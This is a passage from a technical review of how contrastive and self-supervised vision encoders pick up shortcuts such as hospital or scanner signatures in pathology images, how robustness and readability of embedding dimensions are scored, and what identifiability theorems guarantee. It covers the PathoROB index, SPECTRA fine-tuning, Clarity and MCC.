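Zarvandi and colleagues applied KREPES to a million records from Adult, a census dataset used for predicting income. For each attribute, they compared how well the most influential landmarks agreed with a new record and how well random examples did. The landmarks' advantage over random examples was far larger for gender and relationship status than for education and occupation. They interpret this as a reliance on demographic proxies for income. That goes further than the evidence, because the encoder did not learn from income labels, and an embedding can preserve gender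 without a later classifier using it. Still, a lender could use the result to decide which attributes to check in any classifier trained on these embeddings.

Face photographs gave a similar warning. For about a third of Southeast Asian faces, the most influential landmark was an East Asian face.

KREPES explains the simpler model, which only approximates the network. The model and the network ranked predicted probabilities similarly, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.84 on Adult and 0.80 on ImageNet, where 1 means the same order. The landmarks still matter somewhat to the original embeddings. When Zarvandi and colleagues removed the ten most influential landmarks for Adult, the confidence of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by about 0.05, compared with at most 0.0003 when they removed random ones.

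### Whether neighbours share the disease or the hospital

The staining procedure and the scanner affect the colours and sharpness of the whole image of a tissue slide, which gives a classifier a shortcut. If one hospital sends mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, the classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer. Nearest neighbours can reveal this risk if someone has recorded where each slide came from.

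For this purpose, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. For every image in a dataset, they find the $k$ images with the most similar embeddings and count how many share its cancer type and how many share its medical centre. The index is

$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

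with both counts added up over all images. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. They used $k = 50$ and 2,000 small patches of tissue, covering five cancer types and five centres.

Of ten public pathology encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93, as did UNI2-h, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Linear classifiers on the same embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder, but the cancer type with 69% to 83%.

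De Jong and colleagues tested whether the centre also causes mistakes, using two cancers with patches from all five centres. They classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and looked at which neighbours had led to wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, one in five of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

A linear classifier could in theory give no weight to the direction that separates the centres, but in practice logistic regression was more often wrong on the patches that had misled the nearest-neighbour classifier in this way. The problem is therefore probably not limited to nearest-neighbour classifiers.

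Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, developed the test into a public benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They also changed the index. A neighbour that shares both the class and the centre might be close for either reason, so PathoROB ignores it, along with neighbours that share neither. In the notation that Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, use, the index is

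$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

where $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and $OS$ the number with another class from the same centre. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds of neighbour are equally common.

The two indices can differ greatly for the same embeddings. Suppose that 40 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its class and its centre, two share only the class, and eight share only the centre. The original index is 42/48, or 0.88, which seems close to balanced. The PathoROB index is 2/10, or 0.2. Both values indicate that the centre dominates, but the 40 uninformative neighbours move the original index towards 1.

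In the preprint of *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, the PathoROB scores of 20 encoders ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). Encoders with more training data tended to score higher. Combining colour correction of the images with a statistical correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. The 2026 journal version also reports deficits in all 20 encoders.

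### Which of these encoders are contrastive

Most of these results concern encoders trained without negatives. De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders, and Grisi and colleagues list the training methods of nine of them. Eight used DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and the ninth, Phikon, used iBOT. Both methods use self-distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher.

Of the 20 encoders in the study by Grisi and colleagues, 12 used DINO, DINOv2 or iBOT, and three (CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and MUSK) learned from images and text. CONCH is the clearest contrastive example, since its name stands for "contrastive learning from captions for histopathology". CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were among the more robust encoders, while MUSK was in the middle.

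For comparison, de Jong and colleagues also included SRA_MoCo_v3, which uses momentum contrast, a contrastive method that needs only images. A linear classifier identified the centre from its embeddings 69% of the time, less often than for any of the ten main encoders. But it also identified the cancer type only 49% of the time, compared with at least 69% for the others. The encoder's developers had trained it on a small dataset from a single tissue, so it may retain less information of every kind.

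The neighbour test works for any encoder, but a hospital that wants to use a SimCLR encoder cannot estimate that encoder's score from the published results for DINOv2 encoders.

### A score for every image

A single index for a whole dataset can hide images on which the encoder does badly. Grisi and colleagues also found that the PathoROB index can depend on a minority of the images. They used the 11 closest neighbours of each patch in Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph node patches from two centres. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of patches had an informative neighbour among those 11. The first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th closest.

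They therefore search outwards from every patch until they have found five neighbours with the same class from another centre and five with another class from the same centre. If $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ are the average distances to these two groups, the patch's margin is

$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

The margin is positive if patches of the same class are closer and negative if patches from the same centre are closer. For example, if the average distance is 0.3 to patches of the same class and 0.2 to patches from the same centre, the margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3) = −0.2.

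On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for the encoder Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 of the 20 encoders had a positive median. But even for Virchow2, the margin was zero or below on 12.9% of patches, compared with 22.5% for CONCH and 99.3% for Hibou-L. In each of the three sets of patches tested, the worst tenth had a negative average margin for every encoder.

An encoder with a good margin can still reveal which hospital a patch came from. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from Virchow2 embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. Across the 20 encoders, this classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin, so developers who only want to rank encoders could use the classifier instead. The margin is more useful for finding the patches, and perhaps the kinds of patient, for which the embedding reflects the hospital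 more than the disease.

Both the index and the margin depend on labels, so they can detect a signature of the hospital only if someone has recorded the hospital. Sparse autoencoders, which express embeddings as combinations of many learned directions, are one way to search for cues that nobody has thought to record.

An encoder that scores well for robustness to hospital differences may still be affected by differences between patients or slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on prostate tissue from nine slides, each from a different patient at the same centre. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on eight slides to recognise benign tissue and grades of cancer, then tested it on the ninth. Virchow2, which had the highest score on the original robustness index, was right only 47.2% of the time, the joint lowest result. The best encoder, HistoEncoder, reached 59.7%, although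 its embeddings also made it easiest to identify the slide. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, but the results suggest that the robustness index alone is not enough for choosing an encoder, because an encoder can be relatively insensitive to the hospital and still be poor at distinguishing the disease.

### Fine-tuning an encoder to ignore the scanner

Once developers have found a hospital signature, they can use matched images to reduce it. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of its Camelyon embeddings followed the medical centre and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters followed the presence of cancer instead of the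 centre, even though the fine-tuning data included none of these centres.

The repair was less successful for the older Phikon on Camelyon, where the score rose only from 0.011 to 0.244. Neighbours from the same centre with a different class still far outnumbered those with the same class from another centre. Filiot and colleagues also do not disclose their training procedure, so other developers cannot repeat it on their own encoders.

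*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an alternative, SPECTRA, in full. SPECTRA uses tissue that a research group had prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 combinations. A positive pair shows the same tissue location under two different combinations. The negatives are 899 other locations with the same stain and scanner as the positive partner, so the encoder cannot use either to identify the right match. The loss is a weighted form of InfoNCE, and the number of weights trained is under 5% of the number in the encoder.

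SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders in the study. Phikon-v2 went from 0.470 to 0.836, and the others reached 0.888 to 0.909. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each encoder to keep. Two benchmarks not used to make that choice, one on predicting gene activity and one on classifying whole slides, provide better evidence, and average results on both improved for every encoder. However, the confidence scores of several encoders became less reliable.

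A repair could also remove medically useful information. De Jong and colleagues point out that patient populations differ between centres, so the direction that separates the centres may also carry information about disease. SPECTRA reduces this risk by comparing the same or adjacent sections of tissue, which come from the same patients. One measure, the share of neighbours with the same class, still fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 for every encoder, on patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive.

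### Do merged datasets exaggerate shortcuts?

One objection to the COVID-19 experiment is that its designers built the shortcut into the data. Every NIH scan was negative, while 64% of the GitHub scans were positive, so a scan's source strongly predicted its diagnosis. Learning to tell the two collections apart would have helped almost any classifier predict the diagnosis. Such a shortcut might be much less useful to a classifier that a hospital trains on its own scans.

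This is a fair criticism of the 40% false positive rate, because the harm from a shortcut depends on how closely it follows the diagnosis in the training data. Grisi and colleagues showed this by training linear probes on a series of equally sized datasets, which ranged from having no link between class and centre to having the centre completely determine the class. As the link became stronger, probes generally lost accuracy on balanced test data, and they lost more on encoders with low margins. The rank correlation between an encoder's median margin and the accuracy its probes retained was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three sets of patches. The correlation was weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, when the test data came from centres absent from training.

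But merging datasets cannot explain why the encoder represents the shortcut in the first place. Kauffmann and colleagues combined the two collections after PubMedCLIP had already been trained. The Camelyon benchmark has exactly 5,100 patches for each combination of class and centre, so the centre does not predict the class, yet seven of the 20 encoders had a negative median margin. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the centre with 91% balanced accuracy even from the embeddings of a DINOv2 version trained only on everyday photographs. The difference between centres is plainly visible in the images, and an encoder can represent it without having been trained on pathology images.

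Source and diagnosis are also strongly linked in data that researchers routinely use. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that each code for the source of a tissue sample in TCGA belongs to one combination of institution and cancer type. The code therefore identifies the cancer type. A developer can measure how strong the link is in a hospital's own training data and repeat the probe experiment at that strength. This gives a more realistic estimate of the lost accuracy to those who must decide whether a failed test rules out approval.

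## Measuring whether the dimensions can be read

Developers who train encoders to have readable dimensions usually cite scores as evidence of readability, because inspecting thousands of dimensions by hand would take too long. Two common scores compare each dimension with class labels. Among other scores, SEPIN@k estimates how much information a dimension carries that the others lack, and Clarity uses a second neural network to measure the similarity of the images that activate a dimension.

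### Consistency and entropy

Cui and colleagues count a dimension as active on an image if its absolute value there exceeds 0.00001. Let $p_{j,c}$ be the share of dimension $j$'s active images that belongs to class $c$. Semantic consistency (SC) and semantic entropy (SE) are then

$$SC_j = \max_c p_{j,c} \qquad\qquad SE_j = -\sum_c p_{j,c} \ln p_{j,c}$$

Consistency depends only on the most frequent class, while entropy depends on all of them. Entropy is 0 if all active images belong to one class and highest if they are spread evenly over all classes. With the natural logarithm, this maximum is 2.30 nats for 10 classes and 4.61 for 100. Papers usually report the average over all dimensions that are ever active.

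Suppose a dimension is active on 60 birds, 30 planes and 10 boats. Its consistency is 0.60 and its entropy is 0.90 nats. If the remaining 40 images were split evenly among eight other classes, the consistency would still be 0.60, but the entropy would rise to 1.50 nats.

Both scores treat an image that barely activates a dimension like one that activates it strongly. Cui and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy from each class's share of the total activation. If the average activation in the example is 0.5 on birds and 0.1 on planes and boats, birds account for 88% of the total and the entropy falls to 0.43. Another version uses the average activation in each class. As published, its formula divides by the size of the class, which would make the two versions identical on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. But the reported values for the same encoder differ (0.99 and 1.12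 nats), so anyone comparing results should check the code.

### What class labels hide

Ordinary contrastive embeddings are dense, so their consistency equals one divided by the number of classes, the same as random numbers would give. This is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100. Cui and colleagues got these scores at every width they tried, from 64 to 1,024 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and from 256 to 4,096 on ImageNet-100.

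The entropy of total activation has no such fixed value, and for standard contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 it was 2.29, just below the maximum. This is slightly better evidence that the dimensions don't follow the classes. But the calculation uses absolute values, so a dimension that is 0.7 on every cat and −0.7 on every car gets the worst possible score for two classes, although its sign separates them perfectly. A fairer comparison would calculate consistency over the same number of highest-valued images for each dimension. For this reason, the deer and airplanes that Wang and colleagues found along one dimension are more informative than the 10%.

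Very sparse embeddings have the opposite advantage. A dimension that is active on a single image has a consistency of 100%. One that is active on five images has a consistency of at least 20%, even if those images are drawn at random from 100 classes. A method can therefore raise its average consistency just by making each dimension active on very few images.

Cui and colleagues tried to rule this out with a control that keeps only the largest values in each non-negative embedding. Consistency on ImageNet-100 was 14.3% with this restriction and 14.9% without it. However, the control kept 60% of the dimensions, and Wang and colleagues had found that about 90% of the values in such embeddings are already zero. The restriction probably removed very little, so the comparison does not show how much sparsity contributes.

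Measuring consistency with class labels can also give a readable dimension a low score. A dimension that responds only to blue sky is easy to name, but sky appears behind birds, planes and boats, so its consistency is low. Cui and colleagues found that the highest-entropy dimensions in a non-negative encoder captured backgrounds such as grass and water, which they regard as nuisance features. A reviewer looking for shortcuts would want to find such dimensions, since one that responds to printed text on X-rays would also be active across many diagnoses and get a low score.

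The score also depends on how the dataset is labeled. A dimension that is active on all birds and nothing else scores 100% if "bird" is one class, but only 10% if the dataset divides birds into 10 equally common species. A high score does not show which cue the dimension follows. If anglers mostly photograph themselves with one species of fish, a dimension that responds to anglers could score high for that species.

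### Information that no other dimension carries

SEPIN@k needs no labels. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{SEPIN@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I\left(x;\, f_{r_i}(x) \mid f_{\neq r_i}(x)\right)$$

where $f_{r_i}$ is the dimension ranked $i$-th, $f_{\neq r_i}$ stands for all the other dimensions, and $I$ is conditional mutual information. Each term measures how much a dimension adds to what is known about the image once all the other dimensions are known. If two dimensions are exact copies, each adds nothing.

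Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers showing only a bird, only water, both, and neither. One encoder has a dimension for birds and a dimension for water. Each provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information that the other doesn't. A second encoder keeps the bird dimension, but its other dimension is active when a photograph contains either a bird or water but not both. Each of these dimensions also adds 0.69 nats, so the two encoders have the same SEPIN score, even though few people would work out what the second encoder's other dimension means.

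SEPIN can also miss rotations. If the underlying factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are their rotated mixtures, and each mixture carries as much separate information as a pure factor. SEPIN therefore tests for duplication more than for meaning. That is still useful to a reviewer who wants to delete a dimension and needs to know whether others duplicate it.

The result can depend on $k$. Wang and colleagues found a large advantage for non-negative training among the top 100 dimensions, but over all dimensions the scores were 0.0048 and 0.0047, a difference within the margin of error. They estimated the information with a lower bound based on InfoNCE, so scores from different estimators or settings are not comparable.

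### Similarity as judged by another network

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced Clarity as a measure of how easily a person could grasp what a unit's images have in common. They collect the images that activate the unit most strongly, 30 of them in their ImageNet experiments, and embed them with a second network $e$, the judge. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these $n$ images:

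$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\left(e(x_a), e(x_b)\right)$$

The 60 birds, 30 planes and 10 boats from the earlier example form 4,950 pairs, of which 2,250 are within a class. If the judge gives pairs within a class a similarity of 0.7 and all other pairs 0.4, Clarity is 0.54. A judge that gives more weight to the sky might rate bird-plane pairs at 0.6, which would raise Clarity to 0.61 without any change to the encoder.

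Dreyer and colleagues crop each image to the part that activated the unit. This helps with the blue-sky problem, because the crops would show mostly sky, while the whole photographs would show a bird in one case and a plane in another. They also measure polysemanticity to distinguish units with two distinct meanings from vague ones. An algorithm sorts the unit's images into two groups, and the score is 1 minus the similarity between the groups' combined embeddings. A third measure, redundancy, is the average similarity between each unit and its closest counterpart.

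*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Clarity for a different calculation. It averages the similarity of all images on which a feature exceeds 0.001, provided there are at least two. A feature that exceeds this threshold on every image therefore gets the average similarity of the whole dataset, which the paper gives as 0.485 for ImageNet. The sparse autoencoders in the paper's comparison scored about 0.52 and its best encoder scored 0.559, which is 0.074 above the baseline on a scale that ends at 1. The paper also reports the share of features that ever activate and the number active per image, which Clarity does not measure.

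These figures were computed using OpenAI's original CLIP, which is closely related to the encoders under test. An evaluating model may miss the same features as the encoders it evaluates, or detect features that people don't see. Dreyer and colleagues use DINOv2 as their default evaluating model, and most of the encoders that separated tissue slides by hospital were related to it. On such slides, DINOv2 could give a high Clarity score to a dimension that tracks the scanner, even if a pathologist would see nothing in common among the images.

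*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* avoids the choice of a threshold with a related measure, the MonoSemanticity score.

 This 2025 paper uses all images but weights each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs. Only division by the total weight would allow a rarely active feature to reach the scores near 1 that the paper reports.)

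The same paper tested whether people's judgments match the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 participants chose which of two sets of images was more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 93.5% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore separate a very focused feature from a very mixed one, but small differences in score do not reliably match people's judgments. Clarity has a different scale, so the 0.1 figure does not apply to it directly, but a gap of 0.04 between two methods would need its own test with people.

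Dreyer and colleagues compared people with a judge network on a related task. Participants saw three sets of images, two from one neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 85.6% of the time, while the network's similarities gave the right answer more than 97% of the time. The human score may be too high, because the researchers discarded 49 of 108 sets of answers, mostly to remove careless participants. A network's similarities can thus separate two dimensions that some people cannot tell apart.

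### Tests against known factors

Some theorems guarantee that training recovers the true factors behind the data, such as an object's position and colour, apart from the order and scale of the dimensions. Embeddings with this guarantee are called identifiable. Researchers usually check the guarantee on synthetic data, where they know the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined the scores used for such checks:

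- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each factor with a different dimension and averages the correlations of the matched pairs.
- $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the factors a linear model can predict from the whole embedding.
- DCI-D trains a model to predict each factor and checks whether each dimension matters for only one of them.

MCC was the most popular measure, appearing in 25 of the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed. No measure passed all their tests, which used artificial encoders with known correct results so that any wrong score had to come from the measure.

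Correlated factors can make MCC far too high. Suppose one dimension is 0.8 times factor A plus 0.6 times factor B, and another is 0.6 times A plus 0.8 times B. If the factors are independent, MCC is 0.80. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.98, although the dimensions mix the factors exactly as before. This error could easily occur with chest X-rays, since tubes and severe illness tend to occur together. DCI-D can instead be too low, falling close to zero for an encoder that mixes the factors but loses none of them.

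MCC also doesn't penalize missing factors. An encoder that retained one factor out of 10 still scored 1.0, because MCC only counts matched pairs. Extra dimensions can inflate DCI-D. For an encoder that mixed all its factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with 10. $R^2$ was the most reliable of the three, but it cannot distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them, so it gives no more information about single dimensions than a linear probe does.

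Even random embeddings can score well, with an MCC of 0.83 in one setting with half as many dimensions as samples. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. That rule seems too simple because it uses only the ratio. Their own derivation puts the score for noise at roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ for $m$ dimensions and $n$ samples, which is only about 0.06 for 2,048 dimensions and 4,096 images, although the ratio is again one half. Their other recommendation, which is safer, is to report the real score alongside that of a random encoder with the same numbers of dimensions and samples.

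Hospitals rarely know all the factors behind their images, so these scores mostly test whether a method works in the laboratory. A good score on synthetic shapes is weak evidence that the dimensions of an X-ray encoder can be read.

### Asking people

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that interpretability is tied to human judgement, and that automatic scores should be validated against it. In the usual experiment, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images activates the unit strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used this method on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

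Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the design. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because participants could still use the barely activating images to rule out an answer. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the earlier study, at 83% against 80%, but measured from these new baselines, ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23.

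Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps, and a synthetic image that activates it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. A click scored 50 at a place with average activation and 100 at the place with the highest. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

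The study covered six networks and 377 participants. Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each network and used their features rather than the network's own dimensions.

| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
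| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

SigLIP and CLIP, which learned from images and text, scored below the supervised network of the same size, ViT-B, as did the two DINO networks. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least accurately and agreed least about what those features meant. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a dimension.

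Features that responded to a small region were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. Both are calculated from the same kind of heatmap, which could inflate the correlation, but the property also had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement between descriptions, which is measured without heatmaps.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on other tasks, but six networks are too few to establish that. Interpretability's correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. In a sample this small, only correlations stronger than about ±0.8 would have been significant, so a trade-off between accuracy and readability remains possible.

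The results are also a limited guide for hospitals. Participants looked at everyday photographs, and none of the networks was a SimCLR encoder. The researchers left out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which could exclude widespread cues such as scanner noise. They selected the rest for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, which may have favoured the supervised networks.

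### A procedure for reporting readability

No single score is enough, but a developer can combine several with controls that show what each score would be without readable dimensions.

1. **Choose the right vectors.** Measure the output that later classifiers will receive, which is often the encoder's and not the projector's. Use images that were not part of training. Report the number of dimensions, the share that never activate and the typical number active per image.

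2. **Use several sets of labels.** For each dimension, take the same number of images with the highest values, say 100. Calculate consistency and entropy for the diagnosis, and again for the hospital, the scanner and visible objects such as tubes. A dimension that is inconsistent for diagnosis but consistent for scanner is a readable shortcut. Report the spread across dimensions as well as the average, since an average of 50% could mean that half the dimensions are excellent and half are useless.

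3. **Add scores that need no labels.** Calculate Clarity with two different judges, and compare it with the Clarity of randomly chosen images. Use SEPIN@k or redundancy to look for duplicates, and give results for all dimensions as well as the top ones.

4. **Repeat the scores with random weights.** An untrained copy of the encoder shows how much of each score comes from the architecture and the dataset.

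5. **Repeat them on rotated embeddings.** Apply one random rotation to all embeddings. If the scores stay the same, the original axes have no special meaning, however well the encoder separates the classes. Taking an equal number of images per dimension is essential here. With a threshold of 0.00001, almost any rotated embedding becomes dense and drops to the minimum consistency, so the original would look better even if its axes meant nothing.

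6. **Match the sparsity.** Compare encoders of the same width with the same number of active dimensions per image, and check that the restriction really changes the embeddings. To find the chance level for a dimension that is active on 20 images, calculate the consistency of many random sets of 20.

7. **Ask the people who will use the system.** Show radiologists or inspectors a sample of dimensions, chosen partly at random and partly for their weight in the final classifier. Ask them to describe each dimension and to predict where it will respond in new images. Mix in fake dimensions whose example images come from many different ones, as Dreyer and colleagues did in their study of Clarity. If the experts describe the fakes just as confidently and consistently, their descriptions of the real dimensions cannot be trusted.

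## Choosing training pairs that separate the factors

Developers influence what an encoder represents by choosing the positive pairs. Training pushes the encoder to discard information that differs within a pair, and it may keep what stays the same. Several theorems specify when this happens, but most don't guarantee a separate readable dimension for each factor.

### Stain colour as an example

Pathology laboratories stain tissue to make its structure visible, typically turning cell nuclei blue-purple and their surroundings pink. The exact shades differ between laboratories and contribute to the hospital signatures found in pathology encoders. Randomly changing the colours of both views during training can make the encoder less sensitive to those shades. But pathologists also rely on colour, since unusually dark nuclei can be a sign of cancer.

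Whether the encoder keeps that sign depends on how the colours change. Suppose nuclei are darker than their surroundings by 0.3 in a tumour and 0.2 in benign tissue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same brightness to every pixel preserves both differences. A contrast change that multiplies them by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 gives 0.15 to 0.45 for the tumour and 0.10 to 0.30 for benign tissue. Two views of the same tumour can then differ by up to 0.30, while the tumour and benign tissue originally differed by only 0.10, so training pushes the encoder to ignore how dark nuclei are relative to their surroundings. SPECTRA's pairs are safer because their variation comes from real stains and scanners.

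In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues used computer-generated images of objects to measure what augmentations remove. The class column in the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier; guessing among the seven classes would score about 0.14. The other columns give R² for a nonlinear prediction of each factor.

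| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed most of the hue information, as intended. Cropping alone preserved the background hue but lost the object's class, even though cropping doesn't change the class. The background hue was probably enough to match the crops, much as colour histograms were enough in SimCLR. A factor that stays constant within pairs can therefore still disappear from the representation if an easier cue is enough to match them. On tissue slides, a scanner's tint could be that cue.

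### What a theorem can recover

Identifiability theorems assume that an unknown function $g$ generates each image $x = g(z)$ from a list of hidden factors $z$. They describe how the embedding $f(g(z))$ relates to $z$.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution and could have generated the same images. Each factor in these other sets depends on all the original ones. One way to construct such a set is to rescale every original factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the result, and undo the rescaling. Without pairs or further assumptions, a method trained only on the images therefore cannot determine which set is the true one.

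The theorem leaves open whether a method can succeed when its built-in preferences suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by using six methods and seven datasets to train more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which learn by compressing and reconstructing images. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

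Positive pairs add information about how the factors change from one image to another. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, use this to prove a positive result for InfoNCE. They assume that $z$ lies on a sphere, that all points on the sphere are equally likely, and that the positive partner $\tilde z$ follows

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$$

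where a larger $\kappa$ means that partners tend to be closer together. They also assume that different factors never produce the same image, that the encoder is flexible enough, and that the number of negatives grows without limit. An encoder that minimises the loss then satisfies $f(g(z)) = Az$, up to a constant scale, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix.

The proof starts from the loss with unlimited negatives, which measures how well the embedding similarities predict which partners occur. This loss is lowest when the predictions are exactly right, which requires the dot products between embeddings to be proportional to those between the true factors. On a sphere, only rotations and reflections preserve all dot products.

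The encoder thus recovers all the factors, but only up to a rotation, so a single dimension can still mix them. Changing the measure of similarity can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the factors fill a box, and a partner becomes less likely as the sum of the absolute differences between its factors and those of $z$ grows. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that if the loss uses the same measure, only the order, sign and scale of the dimensions remain undetermined. This is because rotation can change the sum. Between (0, 0) and (1, 0) it is 1, but after a rotation by 45 degrees it is 1.41, so a rotated solution no longer has the same loss.

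In their simulations with ten factors, a linear fit from the embedding to the factors explained at least 98% of the variation, even when the distributions violated the assumptions. Individual factors were harder to recover. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was above 98% when the encoder's output was confined to a box. When the output was unbounded and either the data or the loss used a normal distribution for the changes, the MCC fell to between 44% and 60%, compared with 47% for the raw observations.

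### Content as a single block

In the model of Zimmermann and colleagues, every factor can change within a pair. Image augmentation leaves some factors exactly as they were. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the constant factors content, $c$, and those that may change style. They assume that:

- the images depend smoothly and invertibly on the factors
- the density of the factors is smooth and positive almost everywhere
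- every style factor has some chance of changing
- the developer knows the number of content factors.

The factors may depend on one another, and content may influence style. Under these assumptions, an encoder with one output per content factor recovers the content if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(f(x))$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is high when the embeddings are evenly spread. An encoder that depended on style would give some partners different embeddings, which the left-hand term penalises. The entropy term rewards the encoder for preserving all the content. With many negatives, InfoNCE approximates this objective.

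The encoder recovers $f(x) = h(c)$, where $h$ can be any invertible function. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block-identifiability, because the encoder recovers the content factors as a group, without necessarily giving each factor its own dimension. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) illustrates the difference with two encoders for the position of a shape. One outputs the horizontal and vertical positions, and the other outputs their sum and difference. Both retain the same information, but moving the shape sideways changes both dimensions of the second encoder.

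The function $h$ can also be nonlinear, so the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can find a content factor. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a linear fit still predicted the content with an R² of 0.98.

In the same simulations, the embedding predicted style with an R² of only 0.07 when all factors were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content, probably because style could be inferred from the content. This makes it harder to check that a cue is gone. If one hospital sends mostly cancers, a classifier could guess the hospital from the embedding even if the encoder ignored stain colour completely. A test for the hospital should therefore use data in which every hospital has the same mix of diagnoses.

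*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends block recovery to pairs such as an image and its caption. Different functions generate the images and the texts, and each has private factors, such as background noise in the image, that are independent of everything else. Two separate encoders trained with a contrastive loss can each recover the shared content up to its own invertible function.

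The caption thus helps determine what counts as content. Training on scans and radiology reports encourages an encoder to represent a tube if the reports usually mention it, but does little to make the encoder keep a subtle change in the bone that they rarely mention, even though that change is visible in every scan.

### When some factors never change

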